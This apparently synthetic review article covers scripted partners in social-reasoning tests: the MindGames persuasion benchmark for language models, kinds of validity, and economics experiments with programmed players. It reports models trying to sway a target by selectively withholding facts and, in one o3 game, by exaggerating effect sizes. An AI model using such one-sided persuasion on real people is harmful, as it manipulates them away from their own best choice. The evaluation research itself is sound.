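# Scripted partners in tests of social reasoning: what they measure and how far the results apply to real people

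## What a scripted partner is and how a test's validity is judged

A scripted partner, or scripted counterpart, is a participant in a test whose behaviour follows a rule that the experimenter set in advance. It may be a short computer program or a person who has learned a part. Economists and psychologists have long used scripted partners to study social reasoning, which is how someone works out what another party knows and wants and then acts on it. Researchers now use them to test AI models too. Scripted partners are convenient because the experimenter knows beforehand how they will respond, but this also makes them unlike ordinary people, whose responses nobody knows in advance.

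*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes two conversations that show the difference. In one, a human player tries to persuade a program to back one of three education policies. The program answers direct questions but gives no other information. When the player asks what it likes and dislikes, it replies that it dislikes student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness, because the experimenters assigned it these values. When the player thanks it, it replies that it is a perfectly rational agent. The player eventually succeeds by stating what the policies would do, the only kind of remark that can change the program's choice.

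In the other conversation, OpenAI's model o3 tries to persuade a person to choose one of three school-lunch plans. The person says hello, names a favourite plan before being asked, argues the point, admits to "beginning to change my mind", considers the third plan and then agrees with o3. The two exchange goodbyes for several messages. Part of o3's case is about food waste and slow lunch queues, which are not among the facts of the game. Such arguments can persuade a person, but the program cannot take them into account.

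### Predicting a mind and dealing with one

Both conversations seem to call on theory of mind, the ability to understand and use what others know, believe and want. Leslie (1994) credits Premack and Woodruff with introducing the term in 1978. In the best-known test, a child is told a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes away, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" has apparently separated what Sally believes from what is true, which is why psychologists call this a false-belief task. Children can do this by about age four. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, gave a puppet-play version to autistic children and, for comparison, to typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. They suspected that a missing theory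 of mind might explain part of the social difficulty in autism.

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) think it matters that the child in this test only watches. The child may be able to answer correctly without any notion of belief, by using the rule of thumb that people look for objects where they last saw them. People also mostly use theory of mind while taking part in something, not while watching it, and they use it to change what others think as well as to predict what others will do. Some evidence supports the concern about rules of thumb. Early language models did well on written versions of the task, but Moore and colleagues recount that the models' accuracy dropped markedly when researchers slightly changed the stories.

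Interacting with a partner requires more than prediction. To persuade a friend to try a vegan diet, it helps to find out whether the friend cares about animals, the environment or cooking time, and then choose an argument that fits. This is called planning theory of mind, which means using a causal understanding of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change what they do. But an interactive test can still allow shortcuts. A stock argument may persuade many people even if the persuader gives no thought to who they are, and something like that may have happened with the school lunches. Whether a shortcut works depends on the partner, so an experimenter who replaces stories with interaction has to decide what sort of partner to provide.

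### The range of partners

The most tightly controlled partner does the same thing every time, regardless of what the subject does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect, such a partner might defect in every round. This is the simplest kind of programmed player, meaning a scripted partner in an economic game. Economists usually call a programmed player a computer player.

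A tit-for-tat partner is scripted a little more loosely. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The experimenter fixes the rule, but the partner's actions depend on the subject's, so a trusting subject and a suspicious one will meet what look like two different partners. The partner still has a fixed policy, which is a rule that maps what has happened so far to its next action and stays the same throughout the test.

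A naive-rational partner also has a fixed policy, but its choices depend on what it is told. The experimenter gives it values, some starting information and a rule for choosing the option that best satisfies those values given the information it has. It accepts every statement as true, whatever the speaker's reason for making it. One example is the program in the education-policy conversation, from a task called MindGames.

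A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person, such as a customer who wants a refund and is short of time. It has no fixed policy. The experimenter fixes the model and its instructions, but the model generates the rest, so the same instructions can produce a rather different conversation on the next run.

A scripted partner can also be a person playing an assigned role. The experimenter supplies values and information, and perhaps a reward for acting on them, but the person brings their own wording, manners and mistakes. The lunch-plan partner was one such person and was offered a dollar for each best choice. It is unclear how far such an assignment determines what a person does. In 182 of that experiment's 366 completed games, the human target's first choice, made before any persuasion, was not the best one under the assigned values. Moore and colleagues left those 182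 games out of their main analysis.

A person acting for themselves is the least controlled partner. The experimenter still chooses the topic, the channel and the information shown, but has to measure the person's values instead of assigning them. Moore and colleagues did this with a short survey, and first choices did not match the inferred values in 224 of 370 completed games. People may not choose according to their values, or the short survey may have measured those values poorly.

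The order is only approximate in the middle, because an experimenter can rerun a simulated user from the same starting point, which is impossible with a person, but cannot be sure that it will stay in character. Confederates, human partners who work secretly or openly for the experimenter, have no single place in the range. Some follow a script, but Kuhlen and Brennan (2012) point out in *Language in dialogue* that others get hardly any guidance beyond an instruction to act natural.

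### Four kinds of validity

Arguments about which partner to use are mostly arguments about validity, and the word covers several different things.

Internal validity is how well a study's design rules out other explanations of its result. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes an experiment in which the expected effect appeared only among subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. The result alone could not show whether the treatment had worked on these subjects or whether they had acted in ways that supported the hypothesis, quite possibly without meaning to.

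Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability the test is supposed to measure. A child might fail the Sally-Anne task only because the story is hard to follow. According to The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, Debbie Zaitchik introduced a story of similar difficulty in 1990 that involved no false belief. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of a ball in a basket, Anne moves the ball to a box, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. A child who fails this task too may be struggling with the difficulty of such stories rather than with understanding other people's minds.

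External validity is how far a result holds for other people, partners and settings. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, complains of studies in which up to several hundred subjects judge the character of one stranger. Such a study can support a claim about the people judging, but it provides almost no evidence of how well people judge others in general, because only one person is judged. Tests with a scripted partner can have the same problem, with many participants but only one partner. The first MindGames study had 124 human persuaders and a single program. The program's values and information varied across 100 versions of the game, but its method of answering stayed the same.

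Ecological validity, as most researchers now use the term, is how far the test situation preserves the features of ordinary life that matter to the behaviour under study. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a researcher who studies childhood aggression by watching free play in a school yard. Ecological validity differs from external validity, which is how far a finding holds in other settings, though many writers confuse the two. A study can have either one without the other, since a finding from one school yard may not hold in the next and a finding from a bare laboratory may hold nearly everywhere.

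Increasing one kind of validity often reduces another. Moore and colleagues ran the same persuasion game with the program, then with people in assigned roles, and then with people acting on their own values, because each step traded some internal validity for external validity.

### Where "ecological validity" came from

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s with a different meaning: the correlation between a cue that someone can perceive and a fact that they cannot perceive directly. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, illustrate this with guessing a stranger's age from cues such as hair colour, skin, posture and clothing. The ecological validity of hair colour is its correlation with actual age. The correlation between hair colour and the observer's guesses is a separate measure, which shows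 how far the observer relies on that cue. The accuracy of the guesses is a third measure.

Brunswik objected that the laboratories of his day set these correlations at values seldom found outside the laboratory. If a rat always finds food behind the black door and never behind the white one, door colour predicts food perfectly, but most cues in a natural environment are right only some of the time. Brunswik proposed representative design, in which researchers sample situations as carefully as they already sampled people. They say which situations the result is meant for, then draw the test situations from among them. In Hammond's account of the argument, doing this for subjects but not for situations was a "double standard".

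The original idea fits scripted partners well. The education-policy program always tells the truth when a player asks about its values, so its answers are a cue with a validity of 1, while its tone and silences have a validity of 0. With people, both figures lie in between, and much of the skill of reading people is handling cues that are only partly reliable.

In 1998, Hammond thought the newer meaning of "ecological validity" had come into use about 25 years earlier, and he did not know who was responsible. But Orne's 1962 paper already defines the term as appropriate generalisation from the laboratory to situations outside it, and credits that sense to Brunswik. Hammond considered this sense a corruption that confused the cue correlation with representative design. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is less critical, noting that ideas change as people discuss them. The two senses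 are related, because an experiment that distorts how far cues can be trusted is a doubtful guide to life outside the laboratory.

The vagueness of the term "ecological validity" is a bigger problem than its drift in meaning. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) found no agreed definition of the modern term and no agreed way of deciding whether a study has ecological validity. Calling a set-up artificial does not help much. The paper describes an 1899 dispute in which Wesley Mills argued that nobody could expect cats in small enclosures to act naturally. Edward Thorndike, who had put the cats there, replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without naming a concrete fault in them. Holleman and colleagues want researchers to name the setting they mean, such as baking a cake together, sharing a meal or sitting in a waiting room, instead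 of appealing to the "real world". Whether a room is suitable then depends on the research question. For example, a strange laboratory tends to make young children anxious. Urie Bronfenbrenner pointed out in 1977 that this is a serious drawback in a study of how children behave at home, but not in a study of how they react to strange places.

This seems right, and it means that it is not enough to object that a program is not lifelike. A critic has to name a specific encounter, such as a single text chat with a stranger or a talk with a colleague of ten years, and identify something the program lacks that would change the result. Defenders who want to generalise must be equally specific. Some experimenters reject this demand because they only want to know what happens under the conditions that test their hypothesis. Hammond considered this an impasse and asked only that authors make their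 position clear.

### Three positions on the choice of partner

Supporters of fixed partners argue that an experimenter can tell why a subject succeeded or failed only by knowing the rule the partner follows. Supporters of live partners argue that two people build a conversation together, so scripting one side changes what is being studied. Supporters of lifelike simulated partners argue that a language model playing a person can restore much of the variety of human conversation and still be cheap to rerun.

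They disagree on three questions. The first is whether people, or models, behave differently when their partner is artificial, or when they only suspect that it is. The second is what a score against a fixed rule shows about ability, since a high scorer may have understood a mind or may only have worked out a program. The third is whether the results apply to people, which, if Holleman and colleagues are right, has to mean particular people in a particular setting.

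## How a naive-rational partner works: the MindGames persuasion test

Moore and colleagues introduced MindGames in July 2025 and used it again in February 2026 with a newer model. Disputes over scripted partners are often about what the partner can respond to, and the MindGames program has few enough parts to describe completely.

### The rules of the game

Each game pairs a persuader, the person or language model being tested, with a target played by a program. They discuss three proposals, A, B and C, on one of five topics: language models, the Moon, ocean energy, education or school lunches. Each proposal affects three attributes, which for language models are safety, development speed and public trust. A proposal can raise an attribute (+1), lower it (-1) or leave it unchanged (0), so nine facts describe all the effects. The persuader sees all nine, while the target starts with five.

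The experimenters also assign the target a value for each attribute: +1 if it likes the attribute, -1 if it dislikes it and 0 if it is indifferent. To score a proposal, the program multiplies each effect it knows about by the value of the attribute it changes, then adds up the results. Effects it doesn't know about add nothing to the score. The program prefers the proposal with the highest score. "Likes" and "knows" here refer only to entries in a small table of values and effects.

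The persuader must get the target to choose a particular proposal. The persuader speaks first and has eight messages of at most 300 characters each. The target then makes its final choice. A person who succeeds earns an extra dollar. The instructions warn that the target may not know everything about the proposals and that certain information may change its preferences. They call the target "the other player" without saying whether it is human.

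Most combinations of values and facts would make a poor test. If the target already preferred the persuader's proposal, or would prefer it after learning every fact, the persuader could win by doing nothing or by reciting the whole list. Moore and colleagues therefore used a constraint solver, a program that searches for combinations meeting stated conditions. In the games they wanted, the target starts out preferring a second proposal, would prefer a third if it knew all nine facts, and prefers the persuader's if it learns two particular facts. The third proposal is there so that a persuader who reveals everything loses. The solver produced 10,000 such games, and the experimenters drew 100 at random. A persuader cannot win any of these by talking only about their own proposal.

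Each game comes in two versions. In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and can in principle win with a single message. In the hidden condition, the persuader isn't shown this information. The persuader has to realise that it is missing, ask for it, notice when the answers are sufficient, and only then work out which facts to mention.

### A worked example

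Suppose the topic is language models and the target likes safety, speed and trust equally, at +1 each. The persuader wants it to choose A. These are the true effects, with the four facts that the target lacks in brackets:

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | (+1) | 0 | 2 |
| B | (+1) | (+1) | +1 | 3 |
| C | +1 | +1 | (-1) | 1 |

B is the best proposal for this target, but the target knows only one good thing about it. It knows two good things about C and has not learned of C's drawback, so it starts by choosing C. What happens next depends on which of the missing facts the persuader supplies:

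| Facts the persuader reveals | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | C |
| A's speed | 2 | 1 | 2 | C |
| C's trust | 1 | 1 | 1 | C |
| A's speed and C's trust | 2 | 1 | 1 | A |
| All four | 2 | 3 | 1 | B |

The second and third rows depend on how the program playing the target handles ties. When two proposals share the top score, it keeps the one it chose earlier, and it says so if asked for its preference. Good news about A only brings A level with C, so the target stays with C until the persuader also reveals the bad news about C. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this rule always works against the persuader. A person playing the target might well switch to A if the two proposals looked equally good and the persuader clearly wanted A.

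A persuader who has won the target over to A can still lose by revealing too much. If the persuader then mentions B's effect on safety, B rises to 2 and ties with A, and the target keeps A. If the persuader also mentions B's effect on speed, B rises to 3 and the target switches to B. Nothing can reverse this, because the persuader has no facts left to reveal and the program never discards a fact. Moore and colleagues call this a sink state.

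The persuader in this example leaves the target slightly better off, because A is worth 2 to the target and C was really worth only 1. But the persuader also keeps the target from learning about B, which is worth 3.

### From a message to a reply

People and language models write to the target in ordinary English. Moore and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to translate their sentences into entries in the table. GPT-4o receives the latest message, with the conversation so far as context, and looks for two things.

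The persuader's messages can contain disclosures and questions to the target. Disclosures are statements about what a proposal does, and GPT-4o returns them as a list that names the proposal, the attribute and the direction of the effect. Moore and colleagues call the questions appeals. A persuader may ask what the target likes, what it knows about the proposals, or which proposal it currently prefers.

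After that, the language model does nothing more in the turn. Ordinary code adds any new facts to the target's list, recalculates the three scores and picks the highest, keeping the earlier choice in a tie. It then builds a reply from stock sentences, repeating the facts that the persuader disclosed and answering any questions GPT-4o found. If GPT-4o found neither facts nor questions, the code sends the stock paragraph about being a perfectly rational agent, which is what the player who said thank you received.

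The same facts in the same order therefore always produce the same choice. GPT-4o's reading of the messages is less reliable. Moore and colleagues compared its labels with those of one human rater on 74 persuader messages, drawn from the experiments with the program and those with human targets. GPT-4o agreed with the rater on whether a message contained a disclosure in 89% of cases, and on whether it contained a question in 95%. The rater found a disclosure in 34 messages. GPT-4o missed 8 of these and reported none in the other 40.

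That is nearly a quarter, in a game where a single unregistered fact can decide the result. The check also covered only whether a message disclosed anything, not whether GPT-4o identified the right fact. But the program repeats the facts it registers, so a persuader can notice when a reply leaves out something they have just said, and say it again more plainly. Messages to human targets may also be harder to classify than messages to a program that answers in stock sentences. If so, the error rate against the program would be lower than the audit suggests.

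### Why the target is rational, and why it is naive

The target is rational only in the narrow sense that it picks the highest-scoring proposal. Its values are numbers that the program never changes, even if they describe strange preferences.

The program is naive because it accepts what it is told and answers questions about its values and knowledge, even though the persuader may use the answers against it. In the worked example, a warier target would notice that the persuader had praised A, criticised C and avoided B, and would ask about B. The program never asks questions or treats an omission as a clue.

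The target takes what persuaders say at face value, but the software prevents them from reporting false information about the proposals. Persuaders can still give the target a one-sided picture by choosing which facts to reveal, so MindGames tests persuasion by selective truth-telling and doesn't cover lying.

Only a new fact can change the scores, so flattery, appeals to authority and emotional stories don't work. Arguing that the target should care more about trust doesn't work either, because the program has no way to change the target's values.

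One of o3's failed games shows this. The model had to win the target over to proposal A on the language-model topic, in the hidden condition. It opened by praising A for faster progress and higher public trust, then made much the same case in its next two messages, adding points about funding, talent and momentum. The program repeated the facts and ignored the rest. o3 did not check how the target felt about speed and trust until its fourth message. The target disliked both, so praising A for them had counted against it.

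Next, o3 tried to change what the target valued by arguing that faster progress would bring regulation sooner and that more trust would bring more scrutiny. The program replied with its stock paragraph. Later, o3 claimed that the proposal's effect on safety was about ten points in size and the other effects only about three. No effect in the program is larger than one point, so this changed nothing either.

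### How often luck would succeed

Although there are three proposals, a persuader's chance of succeeding by luck is much smaller than one in three, because the target starts on a wrong proposal and moves to another wrong one if it learns everything. To estimate this chance, Moore and colleagues imagine a persuader who makes n disclosures, each chosen at random from the nine facts, with repeats allowed.

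Two of the nine facts are necessary (A's speed and C's trust in the worked example), and two are harmful (B's safety and B's speed). The target already knows the other five, so mentioning them makes no difference. The random persuader wins if it reveals both necessary facts and neither harmful one.

Each disclosure avoids the harmful facts with probability 7/9, so all n of them do with probability (7/9)^n. When that happens, the persuader has in effect been choosing among seven facts. The probability that a particular necessary fact never comes up is then (6/7)^n. There are two necessary facts, so the first step is to subtract 2(6/7)^n from 1. But this subtracts the cases in which neither fact comes up twice over, and their probability, (5/7)^n, has to go back in. Multiplying the two parts gives the chance of winning:

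P = (7/9)^n [1 - 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

For n = 6, the first part is 0.221 and the bracket is 0.340, which makes 0.075, or 7.5%. The neighbouring values are lower:

| Random disclosures | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 2.5% | 4.9% | 6.6% | 7.4% | 7.5% | 7.1% | 6.5% |

Six disclosures is the best compromise for a persuader who chooses facts at random, because disclosing only a few would probably leave out a necessary fact and disclosing many would probably reveal a harmful one.

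The formula may be slightly too strict. It counts a game as lost if even one harmful fact is disclosed, but in the worked example one such fact only produces a tie, and a target that has already moved to A stays with A. If those games count as wins, six random disclosures succeed about 12% of the time. Moore and colleagues used a 10% threshold, which they regarded as generous, for their statistical tests in this experiment. The difference between 10% and 12% matters for a persuader who wins 15% of games but hardly matters for one who wins 30%.

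A score above the threshold shows only that the persuader did better than someone speaking at random. Moore and colleagues note in the later paper that the persuader could still have used simple rules of thumb, without thinking about the target's mind.

### What happened when people and models played

For the first experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited the 124 human persuaders through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person could play up to five games, each on a different topic, and the average was 3.2. After dropping unfinished games and those in which the player rushed or typed almost nothing, the experimenters had about 200 games in each condition. Each model also played 200 games per condition, 40 on each topic. The human players learned only afterwards that their partner was a program.

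The two conditions first ran side by side, but an error meant the experimenters had to rerun the revealed condition later. This makes the comparison between people's hidden and revealed scores slightly less reliable than a fully randomised one. The 2026 paper compares the same human games with new games by o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

| Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
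| o1-preview | about 18% | 78% |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

People beat o3 by a wide margin in the hidden condition, but o3 beat people by an even wider margin in the revealed condition. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. o3's score in the hidden condition was below the 10% threshold, but the difference was not significant.

The 2025 paper is inconsistent about the hidden score for o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. It puts people 11 points ahead of o1-preview, which implies a score of 18%, but it also reports a gain of 68 points from hidden to revealed, which would imply 10%. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because a later passage gives the model's usual hidden score as 20%, and the paper's statistical test places the score above the 10% threshold, although not significantly. If so, the newer model did clearly worse than the older one at the harder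 version of the game, which is a reason to be cautious about claiming that models either have the ability or lack it.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, had a large advantage in the revealed condition, where models could see the target's values. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, won around 70% of these games, while GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which are not reasoning models, won 20% or less. This advantage mostly disappeared in the hidden condition.

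People's average score combines participants who never persuaded the target with others who did so in every game they played. Some of those who succeeded had failed at first and seem to have understood the task after one round. People also won more games as conversations went on. In the hidden condition, they had won none after one message, about 20% after three and 29% after eight. The models' success rate barely changed after the first message.

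### Asking and telling

The conversations suggest why. In an average hidden game, people asked 6.1 questions about what the target knew or liked and disclosed 2.5 facts, close to the minimum of two. o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed more than five facts. To win after disclosing that many, it needed to choose them well, and there is little sign that it did. A persuader who picked five different facts at random would win with 10 of the 126 possible selections, or 7.9% of the time, slightly more often than o3 did.

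In the revealed condition, where there was less to find out, people asked 3.4 questions, down from 6.1, and o3 asked 3.3, down from 4.7. o3 still disclosed 4.0 facts per game, compared with 2.4 for people.

The order of events seems to matter as much as the totals. In the 2025 games, o1-preview disclosed about 2.3 facts in its first message, before it could have learned anything about the target, while people disclosed about 0.5. The model reached the sink state in roughly an eighth of hidden games and almost never in revealed ones, so it could evidently avoid the harmful facts when it could see which ones they were. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%.

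Moore and colleagues infer that people and models have different styles of theory of mind. People, on this account, have a causal model of the target. They understand that its choice results from what it knows and values, so they find out about both before trying to change the choice. o3 relies on associations between observable situations and the kinds of message that tend to succeed in them. These associations are enough in the revealed condition, where the persuader only has to match the listed preferences to the listed facts, but they fail in the hidden condition because nothing on the screen prompts the persuader to look for the missing information. The 2025 paper put the contrast more starkly, describing planning theory of mind as "cleanly present in humans and absent in LLMs".

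The pattern fits this account, but some of the details fit less well. o3 asked about three questions for every four that people asked, and it asked more when the target's mental states were hidden. It differed from people more sharply in how much it revealed and how early. A habit of opening with a full sales pitch would produce the same result, even in a model that understood how beliefs and desires lead to choices.

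The human scores are harder to explain. People did no better, and possibly worse, when the screen showed them what the target thought, though they should have improved if finding this out is the main difficulty in the hidden condition. Moore and colleagues suggest dividing the task into getting the target to state its knowledge and values, and then calculating which facts will change its choice. o3 was good at the calculation but bad at the questioning. People asked readily enough, but many could not do the calculation even when they could see the target's knowledge and values. People lost 78% of these revealed games.

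This division seems more useful than the overall scores. The calculation is demanding, since a persuader may have to keep track of as many as seventeen pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants had trouble reading and understanding the instructions. A score of 29% therefore reflects a mixture of social skill, arithmetic and patience with a complicated screen. It does show that a fair number of people can do the whole task, because the program allows hardly any other way to win so often. But it probably greatly underestimates how many people can plan around someone else's beliefs and desires.

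### Later models

Neither paper tests a model newer than o3, so the results describe models from 2024 and early 2025. The nearest evidence on a later model comes from *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026), which uses a different test. Six models and a group of people were given tasks in which the player must get another character to hold a particular belief, true or false, by moving objects and directing people around, without persuasive conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than the human group, although changes of context affected it more than they affected people.

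GPT-5 can therefore plan several steps ahead to change what someone believes, which counts against any general claim that language models cannot do this. But arranging what a character sees is different from questioning a stranger whose wishes are unknown, and o3 did poorly in MindGames because of the questioning. It is therefore hard to predict from this result how GPT-5 would do against the naive-rational target.

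## The case for scripted partners: separating causes that human partners mix together

When o3 lost a game of MindGames, Moore and colleagues could look for the reason in o3's messages, because the target followed a rule they had written. A loss against a human target is harder to explain. The persuader may have argued badly, but the target may also have misread a message, disliked the persuader's tone or wanted to finish the game quickly.

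Supporters of scripted partners think this difficulty arises whenever both sides are free. Each person's behaviour is partly a response to the other's, so the experimenter can't trace the result to one of them. March (2019) quotes two early versions of the argument in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 90 economic experiments with programmed players. In 1967 the psychologist David Messick called games between two free subjects a "noncontrol method" and recommended programs, which let the experimenter "directly manipulate the nature of the dependence" between the players. Roth and Murnighan used a program in 1978 "to control for differences in subjects' behavior due to differences in their opponents".

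### Early experiments with programmed opponents

Messick (1967), in *Interdependent decision strategies in zero-sum games*, wrote three programs for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The first played the minimax strategy, which minimizes a player's worst possible loss. The second counted how often the subject had made each choice and picked the reply with the lowest expected loss. The third did the same but counted only the subject's last five choices. Fourteen people played against all three, for a total of 150 trials. Their strategies depended heavily on which program they faced, and were effective, though not quite optimal, against each one. If the fourteen had played one another, each would have been adjusting to someone who was also adjusting, and Messick could not have identified what anyone was responding to.

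The problem can be serious even in matching pennies, a simple zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, both show heads half the time at random. A subject who shows heads much more often than that may be bad at randomising, or may have noticed that the opponent favours heads and be exploiting it. If the opponent is a program that shows heads in exactly 60% of rounds, the experimenter knows which side the subject should favour. March reports that people learn to exploit programs that play such games badly, usually over 100 rounds or more. Programs that play the equilibrium strategy have been less informative, because every reply to them earns the same on average. People therefore have no reason to play the equilibrium strategy themselves, and the evidence on whether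 they do is mixed.

Psychologists also wrote programs to play the prisoner's dilemma, and *Effects of programmed strategies on cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oskamp, 1971) reviewed studies that used them. According to March, people in these early studies cooperated more when the program cooperated more often. They also cooperated more with programs that responded to their moves, as tit-for-tat does, than with other people or with programs that cooperated at a fixed rate. This would have been hard to show with two free players, because how often a person cooperates and how closely they follow the other player's moves tend to change together.

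A program can also hold its probability of reciprocating steady, which no person could do. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Pool and Grofman had 41 West German adolescents play three games of 100 rounds each against a computer that reciprocated their latest move with a set probability. They wanted to know whether players would respond to small changes in that probability, as people trying to earn the most should.

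Invented payoffs show why a small change could matter. Suppose a player earns 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Cooperating then costs the player 1 point in the current round, whatever the partner does. If the partner copies the player's last move with probability p and otherwise does the opposite, cooperating now raises the chance of the partner's cooperation in the next round from 1 - p to p. The partner's cooperation is worth 2 points, so cooperating pays when

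2(2p - 1) > 1, which means p > 0.75.

The player should therefore cooperate until the last round against a partner with p = 0.8, and never cooperate against one with p = 0.7. The experimenter knows the rule, so can work out the best response and see how far each player fell short of it. A human partner couldn't keep to either rate for 100 rounds, and probably wouldn't know their own rate.

### What economists use programmed players for

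March sorts the 90 experiments by purpose. The categories overlap, and March assigns some studies to more than one.

| Purpose | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing noise | Replaces players whose behaviour is not under study | Buyers who accept any price below what the good is worth to them |
| Inducing types | Plays a strategy that interests the experimenter | Tit-for-tat players in a prisoner's dilemma |
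| Removing strategic uncertainty | Follows a rule that subjects know, so they needn't guess what others will do | Traders who always offer what an asset is really worth |
| Excluding social preferences | Takes a human player's place but receives no money | Group members who cannot benefit from a contribution |
| Studying human-computer interaction | Is of interest in its own right | Trading algorithms that compete with people |

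Researchers most often use scripted partners to reduce noise, as they did in 31 studies. In 25 of these, the program followed an equilibrium strategy. Programs can also shorten instructions and remove the need to pay extra participants.

Twenty-two studies use scripted partners to induce types, which helps when a theory concerns a kind of player who may not be among the volunteers. According to one theory of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, selfish players will cooperate for a while if they think their partner may be playing tit-for-tat. March describes how Andreoni and Miller tested this in 1993 by giving each subject a known chance of meeting a tit-for-tat program. People cooperated more when that chance was 50% than when there were no programs. To run this test with only human partners, the experimenters would have had to know how many volunteers naturally played tit-for-tat and how many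 the other volunteers believed there were.

Experimenters who want to remove uncertainty or exclude social preferences usually run a game with human partners, run it again with programs, and treat the difference as the effect of whatever the programs removed. This comparison provides the best evidence for the value of scripted partners, but it depends on the programs changing nothing else that matters. March finds that people generally act more selfishly with programmed players, and the experimenter has to decide whether that is the effect under study or an unwanted side effect.

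### Confusion and kindness in public goods games

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. Standard theory predicts that selfish players will contribute nothing. Real players contribute a good deal at first and less as the game goes on. They may be kind, or hope that others will contribute in return, but they may also have misunderstood the game.

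Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, separated these explanations by having some players play without other people who could benefit from their contributions. In the ordinary version, 20 students played in groups of four for ten rounds, with 50 tokens each per round. Players earned one cent for each token they kept, and every member of the group earned half a cent for each token anyone contributed. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver half a cent and earned the other three a total of 1.5 cents.

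In the other version, 32 students each played with three computer players. The computers' total contribution in each round was three quarters of the average total from the human groups, since three of the four players were computers. In the first round the human groups had averaged 124 tokens, so the computers contributed 93. Before each decision, the experimenters told the student what the computers would contribute and that nothing the student did could change it, so contributing could only lose the student money.

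Students contributed 52.8% of their tokens when they played with people and 28.6% when they played with computers. The second figure is 54% of the first, so Houser and Kurzban concluded that about half of the cooperation in the ordinary game came from confusion. According to March, later experiments of the same type have repeatedly found that people contribute about half as much with programmed players as with human ones. Two of them reduced the effect of confusion further by simplifying the game or its instructions, as one would expect if the contributions to computers were mistakes.

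This comparison can also change how earlier results are interpreted. Experimenters often divide people into selfish players and "conditional cooperators", who match what others give, and take the matching as a sign of fairness. But *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016) reports that people divide into the same types when they play with computers. Fairness can't explain matching the contribution of a computer that gets no money, so the comparison shows that a misunderstanding of the game had looked like a moral preference.

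The figure of 54% could be too high or too low, though. A student who contributed in the computer game may have wanted to save the experimenters money or avoid looking greedy, or may not have believed the instructions. Houser and Kurzban mention all three possibilities, each of which would make confusion look more common than it was. The computer game may also have been easier to understand, which would make confusion look less common than it was. March makes a related objection, that announcing the computers' contributions in advance turns a game of simultaneous choices into one where the subject moves second. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* considers such experiments informative but concedes the general objection that a game with computerised group members may not be the same game.

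The objection has some force about how contributions changed. With computers, they fell from 46% of tokens in the first round to 14% in the last, but with people they fell only from 62% to 51%. Houser and Kurzban assume that confusion was equal in both versions and conclude that its decline explains the whole fall in the human groups. But on that assumption, kindness accounted for 16 percentage points in the first round and 37 in the last, so it would have more than doubled while total contributions fell. It seems more likely that students in the computer version learned faster because the game was simpler.

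In a comment on the experiment, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) tested the decline in contributions another way. They kept subjects confused by withholding the information needed to understand the game, and found that learning in this state explained 41% of the change in contributions in a standard game. They treat this as a lower bound. Confusion is clearly a large part of what happens in these games, but estimates of its share depend on how the experimenter removes the other people.

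Programmed partners also have a statistical advantage. Members of a human group react to one another after the first round, so the 20 students in human groups gave only five independent results. The 32 students who played with computers could not influence each other, so each gave an independent result.

### Limited reasoning and fairness in bargaining

Subtraction has also helped to explain why people make generous offers when they bargain. *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (Camerer and Johnson, 1993) describes a three-round game in which two players divide $5.00. The first player makes an offer. If the second player refuses, the sum shrinks to $2.50 and the second player makes an offer. If the first player refuses, the sum shrinks to $1.25 and the first player makes the last offer.

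Players can find the equilibrium by reasoning from the last round to the first, a method called backward induction. In the last round, the first player could keep practically all of the $1.25, because the second player would get nothing by refusing. In the middle round, the second player would therefore have to offer the first $1.25, keeping the other $1.25. So in the opening round, the first player needs to offer only $1.25 and can keep $3.75.

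People offer much more than this. They may care about fairness, fear that the other player does, or never work through the later rounds. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (1998), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, had people play against "robots" that they knew would follow the equilibrium strategy. The average offer was $2.11 to another person and $1.84 to a robot. After the experimenters taught subjects backward induction, the average offer to a robot was $1.22.

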